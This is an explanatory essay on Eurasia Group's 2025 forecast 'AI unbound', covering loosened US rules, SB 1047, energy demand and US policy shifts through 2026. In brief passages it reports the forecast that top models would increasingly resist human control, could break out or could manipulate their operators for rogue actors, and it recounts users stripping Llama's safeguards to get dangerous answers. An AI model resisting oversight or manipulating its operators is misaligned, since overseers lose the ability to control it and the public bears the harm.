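# "AI Unbound": Eurasia Group's 2025 warning about loosening AI rules

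## What is the Top Risks report, and why was AI ranked eighth?

"AI unbound" is the eighth of ten entries in Top Risks 2025, a forecast that the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group published on 6 January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to the White House. The firm's president, Ian Bremmer, and its chairman, Cliff Kupchan, wrote the report. They expected governments to loosen their rules on artificial intelligence (AI) during the year while the technology grew more capable, and the dangers to multiply as a result.

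Eurasia Group publishes its Top Risks report every January. *Top Risks 2025* (2025), the web page that accompanies the report, describes it as a forecast of the political risks "most likely to play out over the course of the year". The forecast covers the calendar year 2025, so strictly speaking, an event in 2026 can neither confirm nor refute it, however well that event fits the report's argument.

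Bremmer, a political scientist, founded Eurasia Group in 1998 to bring political science to investors and corporate decision-makers, according to the firm's *Who We Are*. Its paying clients, as described in the firm's *Figuring out how politics affects your business is what we do*, range from macro hedge funds (funds that bet on interest rates, currencies and whole economies) and institutional investors to family businesses and the largest multinationals. The firm offers them tools to anticipate political risks, manage them and "profit from them". According to Chambers, a publisher that ranks professional firms, Eurasia Group also serves people in government. Top Risks is the part of the firm's work that anyone can read for free, and it presumably helps to sell the rest.

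GZERO Media is the firm's media arm. Bremmer founded it and runs it alongside the consultancy, and it promotes the report each January with a public livestream and a podcast. Its tie to the firm matters because it also grades the report's forecasts. Kupchan, the firm's chairman, also helps lead its global macro coverage, according to the notes to GZERO Media's *The Top Geopolitical Risks of 2025* (2025).

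### The 2025 list

The ten risks, condensed from the summaries that Eurasia Group (2025) released with the report, were these:

| Rank | Title | Forecast for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The G-Zero wins | No power leads, and conflict and instability spread |
| 2 | Rule of Don | Checks on Trump's power as president erode |
| 3 | US-China breakdown | The two countries cut ties without agreed limits ("unmanaged decoupling") |
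| 4 | Trumponomics | Tariffs and deportations raise US inflation and slow growth |
| 5 | Russia still rogue | Russia keeps up sabotage and cyberattacks in Europe despite a likely ceasefire in Ukraine |
| 6 | Iran on the ropes | A badly weakened Iran keeps the Middle East combustible |
| 7 | Beggar thy world | The US and China export their economic troubles to everyone else |
| 8 | AI unbound | AI's capabilities and risks grow without adequate safeguards |
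| 9 | Ungoverned spaces | War zones and failing states go without government or outside help |
| 10 | Mexican standoff | Mexico struggles with Trump's demands while its own finances are tight |

The report's top risk, a G-Zero world, is Bremmer's own idea. The name plays on the G7 and G20, the clubs of leading economies, and describes a world in which no power or group of powers is both willing and able to lead. Bremmer and Kupchan (2025) traced it to three failures. The West did not bring Russia into its order after the Cold War, it brought China in on the mistaken assumption that trade would make the country more liberal, and tens of millions of voters in rich democracies stopped believing that globalisation worked for them. They argued that by early 2025 the United States was able to lead but unwilling, its allies were too weak at home to take over, and China lacked the legitimacy and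 was too preoccupied. They saw Trump as more an effect of this than its cause. In a TED interview on the day of publication, transcribed in The Singju Post's *The Biggest Global Risks for 2025* (2025), Bremmer called the president-elect "the leading symptom" of the G-Zero world.

Bremmer and Kupchan described this vacuum as "the force behind all the Top Risks in this year's report". A cause shared by all ten risks does little to explain any one of them, but they were more specific about AI. They expected that, without a leader, the channels through which Washington and its allies coordinate AI policy would disappear. They saw "the biggest danger" in the third-ranked risk, worsening relations between the US and China, because mistrust between the two would make a meaningful agreement on AI safety unlikely and speed up the race to build stronger systems. The eighth-ranked forecast therefore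 depends partly on the third, and steadier relations between the two countries in 2025 would have removed one of the main reasons for it, whatever happened to domestic regulation.

The report also lists three "red herrings", Eurasia Group's term for issues that get a lot of popular attention but are unlikely to cause serious trouble in the coming year. For 2025, these were that Trump would fail in foreign policy, that Europe would break apart and that the global energy transition would stall. The label applies only to that year. For example, according to the notes to GZERO Media's *Ian Bremmer explains the 10 Top Risks of 2025* (2025), the firm expected Trump's methods to weaken American alliances over time but to bring more wins than failures in 2025.

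Subjects also move quickly between the two lists. Eurasia Group (2024) listed a US-China crisis as a red herring because it believed Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both wanted calm. A year later, it ranked the US-China relationship as the third-largest risk. Eurasia Group (2026) then put US-China conflict back among the red herrings. AI's position also changed a great deal in a year.

### "Ungoverned AI", the entry of 2024

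In January 2024, Eurasia Group ranked AI fourth, under the title "Ungoverned AI". The entry began with the apparent progress on regulation in 2023 (Eurasia Group, 2024). Leading American AI companies had accepted voluntary standards at the White House, and the US, China and most of the G20 had signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in Britain. President Biden had issued an executive order on AI, the European Union had agreed on its AI Act, and the United Nations had convened a high-level advisory body on AI. Eurasia Group still expected the gap between the technology and its governance to widen, and gave four causes.

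"AI Unbound" named politics as the first cause. It expected governments to settle for measures they could all agree on and that companies did not feel as a constraint on their business. The likely results were patchy testing of the most important models, no common position on open-source AI, and no duty to assess a tool's effects on people before its release. The second cause was inertia. Leaders have limited attention, which wars and the economy would take up, and after that only a major crisis would bring AI back to the top of the agenda. The third was defection. The new commitments were mostly non-binding, so governments and companies would drop them, or never join, once they saw how much money and power was at stake. The last cause was the speed of the technology. "AI Unbound" estimated that AI's capabilities were doubling roughly every six months, three times as fast as Moore's law,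 the old rule of thumb for progress in computer chips.

Only the last of these four causes is about AI itself. The other three could apply to almost any lucrative technology, which is perhaps why the authors thought regulating AI mattered less than constraining the incentives behind it. They saw the technology as already "well beyond plausible containment". Defection is the cause closest to what "AI unbound" forecast a year later, that governments would abandon safeguards they had already adopted.

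Eurasia Group singled out two dangers for 2024. The first was disinformation. Four billion people were due to vote that year, and the firm expected domestic and foreign actors, Russia above all, to use AI-generated material to influence campaigns and undermine trust in democracy. It rated AI-made and algorithm-driven disinformation the most likely trigger of a crisis in global democracy. The second danger was proliferation. It expected more countries and companies to acquire advanced AI, and open-source models to help rogue actors develop weapons and to make accidents more likely.

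Bremmer was a member of the UN advisory body, as the 2024 entry discloses in a parenthesis, so he was forecasting that an effort he took part in would fall short. His membership gave him a close view of how governments negotiate over AI, but also an interest in concluding that such efforts needed far more support. Both probably matter when reading either AI entry. He and Kupchan did not oversell the UN's work, though. They thought an international scientific panel on AI, modelled on the one for climate change, would be a useful first step but would take time and would not fix the safety risks on its own.

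In December 2024, GZERO Media reviewed the year's ten risks in *A look back at the Top Risks of 2024*. The review said AI had distorted politics in places like Romania, South Korea and Pakistan, "but these technologies remain in their infancy", with far greater disruptions still to come. The writer, Willis Sparks, disclosed having contributed to the Top Risks reports for 20 years, so this was a self-assessment by the wider firm. Sparks called the forecast on the Middle East "dead-on" and the one on Ukraine "another strong call", but gave the AI forecast no such praise. Sparks assessed how much disruption AI had caused, but not the forecast's central claim that technology would outrun governance. That claim could be true even without much disruption, because rules can fall far behind a technology for years before the gap causes problems.

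### From third to eighth

AI has been on the list every year since 2023, though never twice for the same reason.

| Year | Rank | Title | Main worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | Weapons of mass disruption | AI-made disinformation helps demagogues and autocrats |
| 2024 | 4 | Ungoverned AI | Technology outruns the new efforts to govern it |
| 2025 | 8 | AI unbound | Governments loosen rules and cooperation falters |
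| 2026 | 8 | AI eats its users | AI companies under investor pressure exploit their users |

Eurasia Group's *The Top Risks of 2023* (2023) ranked generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and video on request, third. The entry was called *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (2023), a title the authors had ChatGPT, then a few weeks old, produce in under five seconds. They expected political actors to build large numbers of human-like bots at low cost, Russia to step up influence operations against NATO countries, and China to tighten surveillance at home. They also expected companies to face impersonated executives and faked waves of public anger. The entry did not cover accidents or loss of control, which came up two years later. AI's fall from third to eighth is therefore not a direct comparison, because the authors were ranking a somewhat different danger each time.

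Eurasia Group ranks the risks by "impact, imminence, and likelihood", Bremmer said in Big Think's *The 10 biggest world threats of 2023, ranked*. AlterNet quoted him naming the same three criteria in a video for the 2026 report. Neither remark gives the weight of each criterion, and the 2025 AI entry contains no score or probability from which a reader could work out why it ranked eighth.

The authors gave no reason for AI's drop from fourth to eighth. The opening of the entry, reproduced in Eurasia Group's *AI unbound* (2025), mentions "last year's Top Risk #4" but does not comment on the change. Bremmer did not bring up the drop when he discussed the AI entry in the TED interview or when he went through all ten risks in Big Think's *10 biggest world threats of 2025, ranked* (2025). CBS News' *International leadership, Trump's presidency and AI named as geopolitical risks for 2025* (2025)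 did point it out.

Any explanation is therefore an interpretation. The simplest is that more urgent risks pushed AI down the list. Four of the seven entries above it in 2025 (Rule of Don, US-China breakdown, Trumponomics and Beggar thy world) concern Trump's return or the economic rivalry with China, and none of them had been on the 2024 list in that form. Eurasia Group expected new tariffs, possibly within weeks of the inauguration. The risk from AI was hardly as imminent, so it could have dropped four places even if no one at the firm thought it had become less dangerous.

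AI may also have ranked lower because 2024 was a quiet year for it. Sparks's review hints at this by remarking that China's weak economy, ranked sixth that year, could have been fourth, which was AI's place. But Bremmer and Kupchan don't seem to have grown calmer. They had stressed disinformation and proliferation in 2024, whereas in 2025 they wrote of a growing risk of "a catastrophic accident or an uncontrollable AI 'breakout'", and Bremmer told viewers of Big Think that the dangers were "coming faster than you think". Competition from other risks therefore explains the lower rank better than reduced concern about AI does. AI may also have ranked lower because two of the forces behind the risk, the leadership vacuum and the quarrel with China, were already listed first and third.

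In 2023, Bremmer said of that year's eighth-ranked risk, political division in the United States, that its position "kinda means it almost didn't make the list". If the same holds for 2025, Eurasia Group thought AI only just belonged among the year's ten most important political risks. The ranking also gives more weight to harm to large economies. Bremmer told Big Think that ungoverned spaces, ranked ninth, were not a high-level risk because so many of them have little knock-on effect on the major economies, although tens of millions of people in Sudan alone were in severe distress. Ranking risks this way makes sense for a firm whose clients are investors and multinationals, but it is a poor measure of total human harm.

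A one-year ranking is an even poorer guide to dangers that build up over decades. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year. Each January, a forecaster could reasonably rank it below a trade war that was almost certain to start by summer. Yet if the chance stayed at 2% and each year were independent of the last, the probability of at least one catastrophe within 20 years would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. A risk ranked low for one year could therefore be very large or small in the long run. Eurasia Group had drawn this distinction in 2024, when it called AI a "gray rhino", meaning a large, obvious threat that people neglect. It wrote that AI might or might not disrupt markets or geopolitics that year, "but sooner or later it will".

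## What did "AI unbound" argue?

Bremmer and Kupchan acknowledged that the European Union, the Council of Europe and the United Nations had all made progress on AI governance in 2024, but thought these efforts would fall behind without strong, lasting support from governments and companies. They saw little such support. In 2023, leading researchers had called for a six-month pause in AI development, and world leaders had gathered at Bletchley Park. By January 2025, Bremmer and Kupchan wrote, most governments hesitated to regulate AI for fear of losing its economic benefits, and technology executives who had once warned of its dangers were publicly playing them down.

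### American rules

Trump had promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, and did so on his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Bremmer and Kupchan feared that repeal would "dismantle safety testing procedures for high-risk AI systems", along with measures on accountability and transparency. The order was less strict than that description suggests. Its text in the Federal Register (2023) required companies building the most powerful models to tell the government about their training plans, who held a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), how they protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do harm.

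The reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequence data. Until the government issued guidance on testing, companies had to report any tests they had run on whether a model could help with biological weapons, exploit software flaws, influence events or copy itself. But the reporting section set no standard for models to pass and gave the government no power to block a release. With repeal, the government therefore stood to lose mostly information, along with the work on testing guidelines that the order had started.

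"AI Unbound" predicted that Trump would give influence to Silicon Valley figures such as the investors David Sacks, Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen. It said they saw AI guardrails as "woke", cumbersome and a handicap against China. Although Elon Musk had long worried that AI could threaten humanity's existence, the paper predicted that he would put more effort into using AI to cut regulation than into regulating AI. It also noted that his company xAI ran one of the world's most powerful computing clusters.

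They did not expect the states or Congress to fill the gap. The most significant state proposal, California's SB 1047, had already failed. AGORA's database of AI laws has the full text, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, as well as expensive modifications of them. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against intruders, write a safety protocol, publish a redacted copy and be able to shut the model down promptly. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. The bill would have prohibited release if the risk of such harm was unreasonable. It would also have required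 yearly outside audits from 2026 and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours.

SB 1047 would have gone much further than Biden's order, because a developer could have broken the law just by releasing a dangerous model. Bremmer and Kupchan thought no other state had the clout to match it, and that the states would leave companies with "a confusing patchwork" of rules. They considered a comprehensive federal law unlikely despite interest from both parties, but said the California bill might come back in 2025. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, its successor, SB 53, was narrower and required developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks, but did not set the standards they had to meet.

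### Open-weight models, Europe and the allies

"AI Unbound" argued that while American regulators were stuck, open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, were spreading beyond anyone's control. (The paper calls them "open-source".) Anyone with basic technical skills could use one on a personal device, many had minimal safety guardrails, and people could pass copies directly to one another. In the TED interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Bremmer added that people were altering Llama, Meta's open model, to get around its restrictions, and that some of his staff had tried altered versions and got answers to dangerous requests. The anecdote shows that users can remove a model's safeguards, but not how much a criminal would gain from doing so.

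Biden's executive order also mentioned the removal of safeguards as a security risk of open-weight models, but its section on these models only directed the Commerce Department to gather views on what to do. The order never restricted the models, so repealing it did not lift any limits on them.

In Europe, Bremmer and Kupchan saw "buyer's remorse and regulatory fatigue" over the AI Act, the world's most comprehensive AI law. European policymakers now wanted their own AI industries, and treated talk of existential risk as a distraction from nearer concerns such as jobs, sustainability and intellectual property. "AI Unbound" also pointed to the next international summit, due in Paris in February 2025. Britain had launched the series as the "AI Safety Summit", but the Paris meeting would be called the "AI Action Summit" and have a broader agenda with more emphasis on growth. Bremmer told TED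 that the new name "tells you a lot". It was a fair sign of priorities but little evidence of whether the EU would weaken its law, and the paper made no specific forecast about that.

"AI Unbound" predicted that the Trump administration would dismantle the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, a forum for coordinating technology policy, and step back from joint work on AI in the G7. But it said technical collaboration would probably continue among the AI safety institutes, the government bodies that study and test advanced models. It predicted little help from developing countries, most of which cared more about getting access to AI than about reducing its risks.

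### China and the race

Eurasia Group considered relations with China the biggest danger. They mattered because the two governments had only just begun to talk about AI safety, and had taken more than a year to agree to keep AI out of decisions on nuclear weapons. The firm expected even slower progress under Trump, for reasons it gave in the report's third entry. Under Biden, it wrote, the two sides had managed the decline in relations through 25 high-level channels, coordinated by Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and China's Wang Yi. The firm expected few such channels under Trump, and thought China might suspend military and other diplomatic contacts in retaliation for tariffs.

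"AI Unbound" says that the safety dialogues "face an uncertain future". Bremmer went further in the interview and predicted that Trump would "probably" stop the AI dialogue with China. The hope had been that such talks would eventually help prevent an arms race like the nuclear one with the Soviet Union. Washington and Moscow signed several arms-control treaties while they were enemies, so mistrust need not rule out agreement. But those treaties came after years of crises, and missiles are easier to count than AI models, so Bremmer and Kupchan had good reason not to expect anything similar within a year.

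"AI Unbound" predicted that, without an agreement, the race to build frontier models (the most capable of their time) and artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, human-like abilities) would speed up. It illustrated the pace of the race with a chart of OpenAI models approaching human-level scores on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a test of abstract reasoning. It predicted that new models would work as "agents" that pursue goals with little supervision, act on real-world systems and adapt to unexpected events, and that people would use them to manipulate markets and spread disinformation more efficiently. It also forecast that the most advanced models would "show increasing signs of resistance to human control".

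From this, "AI Unbound" concluded that the risk of a catastrophic accident or an AI "breakout" would grow. It did not define a breakout, but presumably meant a system escaping its developers' control. Most of its examples were more mundane. An AI managing supply chains could accidentally cause shortages of essential goods, and trading agents could set one another off until a market failed. Both could happen without an AI resisting human control. The paper also warned that models might learn to manipulate their human operators on behalf of rogue actors, and that AI in weapons would bring autonomous warfare closer. It expected accidents to do the most damage where hospitals, financial firms and operators of other critical infrastructure had come to depend on AI.

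"AI Unbound" expected little from politics and argued that meaningful constraints on AI would probably come only when developers ran into "hard limits on data, compute, energy, or funding". Bremmer told TED that regulation was so inadequate that people would find out where things break only "when they break". The interviewer, Helen Walters, suggested that it would take a catastrophe for people to take the problem seriously, and that even that might not be enough, as with American gun control. Bremmer thought that was probably right. A shortage of chips or money would do far less harm than a disaster, but it would only slow the building of new models and would not affect the open-weight models already on people's computers.

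### The energy box

A box in the report, "The AI–energy reckoning", covers the one limit that Eurasia Group expected AI to hit during 2025. According to the box, GPT-4 reportedly took over 40 times as much energy to train as GPT-3, enough to power 1,000 average American households for five to six years. At about 10.5 megawatt-hours per household a year, that is 50 to 65 gigawatt-hours. The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres worldwide used about 415,000 gigawatt-hours in 2024 (cited in Bahi 2026, *TokWatt*, a database of published estimates of AI's energy use). Training GPT-4 would therefore have taken roughly one 7,000th of that.

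The box also says that a typical chatbot query takes roughly ten times the energy of a conventional Google search. This was a common claim, based on an estimate of about 3 watt-hours (Wh) per query. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use* called that figure a likely overestimate and put a typical query to GPT-4o, the ChatGPT model of the time, at about 0.3 Wh. Google had reported the same amount for a web search in 2009. Later figures are similar:

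| Use | Energy | Compared with a 2009 web search |
|---|---|---|
| Median text prompt to Google's Gemini, May 2025 | 0.24 Wh | 0.8 times |
| Short chatbot answer | 0.34 Wh | 1.1 times |
| Answer from a reasoning model | 4.7 Wh | 16 times |
| One task given to a coding agent | 150 Wh | 500 times |

The Gemini figure comes from *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025). Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, who work at Google, measured the company's own servers, including idle machines and cooling but not model training. The other three figures are Bahi's reference values. Epoch AI estimates that a reply from a free chatbot uses about 0.6 Wh, including a share of the energy used to develop the model, which is only twice the old search figure.

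By 2025, the claim was about ten times too high for ordinary chat. It may have been reasonable a little earlier. Elsworth and colleagues found that the energy for a median Gemini prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year, which implies about 8 Wh in May 2024, or more than 25 old web searches. The claim is also too low for the agents that the entry expected to spread. Bahi calculated that a billion chatbot messages a day draw only about 14 megawatts. If a billion people each gave agents ten tasks a day, on top of some chat, they would need about 63 gigawatts, close to the average power of all the world's data centres in 2026. The agent figure is uncertain because it rests on one analyst's usage logs, but unless it is far too high, agents still need much more energy than chat.

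The box's forecast for total demand looks more plausible. Bremmer and Kupchan cited a projected 160% rise in data-centre power demand by 2030, without naming a source or a starting year. In the International Energy Agency's main scenario, cited by Bahi, consumption rises 128%, from 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 to 945 in 2030. The research firm Gartner expects a rise of at least 168%, from 447 in 2025 to more than 1,200 in 2030. Bremmer and Kupchan's figure falls between the two. All three forecasts cover data centres as a whole, though, and Gartner attributes only 31% of consumption in 2026 to servers built for AI.

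Bremmer and Kupchan expected the strain to cause price surges and power cuts, especially in places like Texas and the Washington area, where data centres were growing faster than the grid. Technology companies were signing long-term power contracts and investing in fusion and small nuclear reactors, but the authors thought these companies would put their climate pledges second and buy dirty power as well as clean. The Gulf states have energy and capital but little water for cooling. Bremmer and Kupchan saw an opportunity for them, but expected Washington and Beijing to press them to choose a side.

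This seems to conflict with the main text, which says that AI's capabilities would grow "unchecked" until developers hit hard limits. If energy was already a "very real constraint" in 2025, they were already hitting one. The two passages are compatible if the box means that scarce power would determine where companies built data centres, and at what cost, without stopping them from building better models. Most of the box supports that reading.

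### Weak points in the argument

Much of the erosion described in "AI unbound" was not Trump's doing. Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor, vetoed SB 1047 more than a month before the presidential election, amid what Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, described as staunch resistance from many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI. Europe's second thoughts and the priorities of developing countries also had little to do with Trump. Bremmer and Kupchan did not claim otherwise. They blamed a fear of missing out on AI's benefits that most governments shared, and they considered Trump a symptom of the leadership vacuum. But they used the word "erosion" loosely, since California and Congress could not lose laws they had never adopted. The existing safeguards they expected to disappear were mainly Biden's order and the talks with allies and China.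 Those were largely in Trump's hands, so the losses they forecast for 2025 depended heavily on him.

The lack of probabilities is a second weakness, and several of the forecasts also come with no way to tell whether they came true.

| Forecast for 2025 | How confident the authors were | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Trump repeals Biden's AI order | Report: "promised"; interview: "probably" | An official act |
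| No comprehensive federal AI law | A law is "unlikely" | Whether Congress passes one |
| The EU-US technology council goes | Report: "will"; interview: "likely" | Whether it still meets |
| AI safety institutes keep working together | "Probably" | Joint tests or research |
| Trump ends the AI dialogue with China | Report: "uncertain future"; interview: "probably" | Whether talks continue |
| No meaningful US-China deal on AI safety | A deal is "unlikely" | Depends on what counts as meaningful |
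| Top models increasingly resist human control | "Will" | No measure given |
| The risk of a catastrophe or breakout grows | "Will" | No measure given |

Unlike most of the political forecasts in "AI Unbound", the technical ones are hard to check. Neither a year without a catastrophe nor a single accident would settle whether the risk of catastrophe had grown. Eurasia Group could have given rough odds, as forecasters routinely do for events that have never happened, and it already compares likelihoods when it picks the year's risks. Still, there was no track record of AI breakouts from which to calculate odds, a figure such as 3% could have given readers a false sense of precision, and executives can act on a warning without a number. Even without odds, "AI Unbound" could have said what would count as resistance to human control.

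The most serious problem is that "AI Unbound" assumes the lost rules would have reduced the dangers it describes. It offers no evidence for this, and it concedes that existing efforts were not enough to keep pace with the technology. Biden's order would not have stopped anyone from releasing a risky model. SB 1047 could have, but only if the model was very expensive. The bill's shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control, so it would not have reached a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, argued that a focus on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. Newsom had political reasons to find fault with the bill, but his point applies to several of the entry's examples, such as a trading program, which could help crash a market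 even if it cost less than $100 million.

The best reply is that even weak rules can help a government notice dangers early. Officials who receive test results can see that models are getting better at writing cyberattacks or copying themselves, and can ask for stricter rules before anything goes wrong. Biden's order also required the agencies that oversee critical infrastructure to assess every year how AI might make it more likely to fail, which is close to what worried Bremmer and Kupchan. Newsom supported some form of regulation even in his veto message, writing that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and that "safety protocols must be adopted". It is therefore plausible that losing the rules would leave governments less prepared. But this does not show that an accident became more likely in 2025, because the rules would have reduced that risk only if officials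 had understood the reports and acted on them within the same year.

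## Did governments loosen AI rules and stop cooperating, as forecast?

In 2025, most governments behaved roughly as Bremmer and Kupchan had expected, although several American states did more than they had thought likely. In 2026, which the forecast did not cover, the Trump administration changed direction on both powerful AI models and talks with China.

| Forecast for 2025 | What happened in 2025 | What changed in 2026 |
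|---|---|---|
| Trump repeals Biden's AI order | He did so on 20 January | Washington sought early access to top models and forced two off the market for weeks |
| No comprehensive federal AI law | None passed | Bills, but still no law |
| The states do not fill the gap | California and New York adopted laws on frontier models | Illinois added outside audits |
| Europe has second thoughts about its AI Act | The European Commission proposed delays | Some duties slipped, but powers over the largest models took effect |
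| The US coordinates less with its allies | It refused to sign the Paris declaration | Talks turned to access to American models |
| Trump ends the AI dialogue with China | No known session | A new dialogue and a channel for AI incidents |
| No meaningful US-China deal on AI safety | None | Broad pledges |

### Washington in 2025

The repeal of Biden's AI order was easy to forecast because Trump had promised it. The prediction that David Sacks would gain influence was also easy, because Trump had named him the White House's lead on AI a month before the report came out.

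Three days after the repeal, Trump signed a replacement order, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which credits America's lead to its free markets, research institutions and entrepreneurial spirit. The order gave officials 180 days to write a plan for enhancing "America's global AI dominance" and told them to review what agencies had done under Biden, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *EO Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. It created no new duty for developers to report safety tests.

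The White House published the resulting plan, *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025), in July. Its three parts covered innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. Most of it aimed to speed up AI, but it also called for the government to test frontier models for national security risks.

That job fell to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Commerce Department had formed from the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote in May 2026 that CAISI still evaluated frontier models before release on a voluntary basis. Anthropic and OpenAI had taken part since 2024, and many other leading developers had just joined. The think tank was arguing against compulsory review, so it had reason to present voluntary review favourably, but the agreements are hard to dispute. "AI unbound" had warned that repeal would dismantle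 safety testing. Repeal ended the duty to report, but much of the testing continued.

As predicted, Congress passed no comprehensive AI law. It did pass the Take It Down Act, a narrow law against publishing intimate images, including AI-made ones, without consent.

### The administration's case for deregulation

The administration defends its approach on two grounds, innovation and competition with China. The Action Plan opens with a statement by Trump that rivals are racing to exploit AI, which makes "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a matter of national security. A later White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), attributes the country's lead partly to its refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". It also credits Trump with spurring growth and investment by removing Biden's constraints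 on developers. The implied argument is that rules slow American companies but not Chinese ones, so a cautious United States would end up living with AI built by someone else.

Biden's order is a poor example of such a burden, because it mostly required companies to hand over information, and AI investment was soaring while it was in force. The case is stronger for rules that might have followed, since officials could have turned the reporting duties into licensing, and state legislatures were considering many AI bills.

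It is also unclear whether lighter rules helped the United States stay ahead of China. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reported that Chinese open-weight models went from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter's customers are only part of the market, and they are drawn by low prices as well as quality. The article also criticised American limits on chip exports, not deregulation. Still, the figures suggest that how strictly Washington regulates its own developers is only one influence on the race, and possibly a small one.

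Events in 2026 made another argument for deregulation look somewhat stronger. The James Madison Institute warned that even a well-meant regulatory choke point would "inevitably become a tool of political power".

### Washington's turn in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The White House drafted an order on such models but withdrew it after technology executives had gathered for the signing, according to *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026). Trump signed a new version on 2 June.

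The order told the National Security Agency and other bodies to devise a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance.

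Trump's order only partly resembles the Biden requirement he had revoked, although PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) described it as closely mirroring that requirement. Companies had to report under Biden's order but did not have to give officials the model itself, which Trump's order asks them to provide voluntarily. The threshold in Trump's order depends on hacking ability alone, whereas Biden's reporting rules also covered biological weapons and self-copying. The order was still a clear change of policy. Hashim's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* quotes Dean Ball, who had helped to write the Action Plan, calling it a mistake and "a significant loss for the Sacks/accelerationist wing".

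The government went much further on 12 June, ten days after the signing, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable was the version for general use and had more safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

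*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the two sides' very different accounts of the reason for the directive. Sacks said a trusted partner of both the company and the government had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards, in a way that could make a cyberweapon work, and Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow technique that had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. The company said the directive did not specify the security concern, and the government had given it only verbal evidence of the technique. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

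The legal basis was also uncertain. Rozenshtein thought the Commerce Department had probably used its power to impose an export licence requirement by letter, without the usual public consultation. The department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. A foreigner who types a question into a model on an American server does not receive the model's weights, and export controls have not traditionally covered such remote use. Rozenshtein considered the authority plausible, but only if the government could show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak.

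The government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, then lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored both models by 1 July. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that as relations calmed, and perhaps in return, the company promised to give federal authorities its frontier models for testing before release.

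On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that OpenAI said this should not become "the long-term default". RANE, a risk intelligence firm, warned that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors, the same argument the administration makes for deregulation. OpenAI got permission for a broad launch on 8 July.

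The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argued that the administration's steps together amounted to a licensing system, though no single one did, because they let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Its author, Adam Conner, works for a progressive think tank and distrusts Trump, but does not object to government intervention as such. Conner thought the action against Mythos might have been legitimate, and wanted Congress to set rules, with review by the courts. In October, Conner repeated the description in a Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026), and pointed out that outsiders still did not know which models the voluntary framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with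 foreign governments.

The description fits what happened in June and July, when one company needed the government's consent to restore its models and another waited for consent before a launch. It is harder to judge whether it fits as a permanent system, because the administration has kept the framework secret. Officials finalised the framework in August, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found it still unpublished a month later. In November, officials refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The testers' independence is also in doubt. The Commerce Department's centre now has "Super Intelligence" in its name, and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report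 informally to a White House office.

None of this makes the forecast for 2025 wrong, and it only partly contradicts the argument behind it. Bremmer and Kupchan expected governments to hold back for fear of losing AI's benefits. By mid-2026, under the same president, fear of a particular model had overcome that reluctance. But the framework that replaced Biden's rules relies largely on officials' discretion, so developers have little idea what they must do to make a model safe enough. It also has a large gap. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework leaves out open-weight models, which "AI unbound" described as already spreading beyond control.

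Trump continued to speak in favour of deregulation. On 19 November 2026, he told foreign leaders in Shenzhen that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but said "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

### The states

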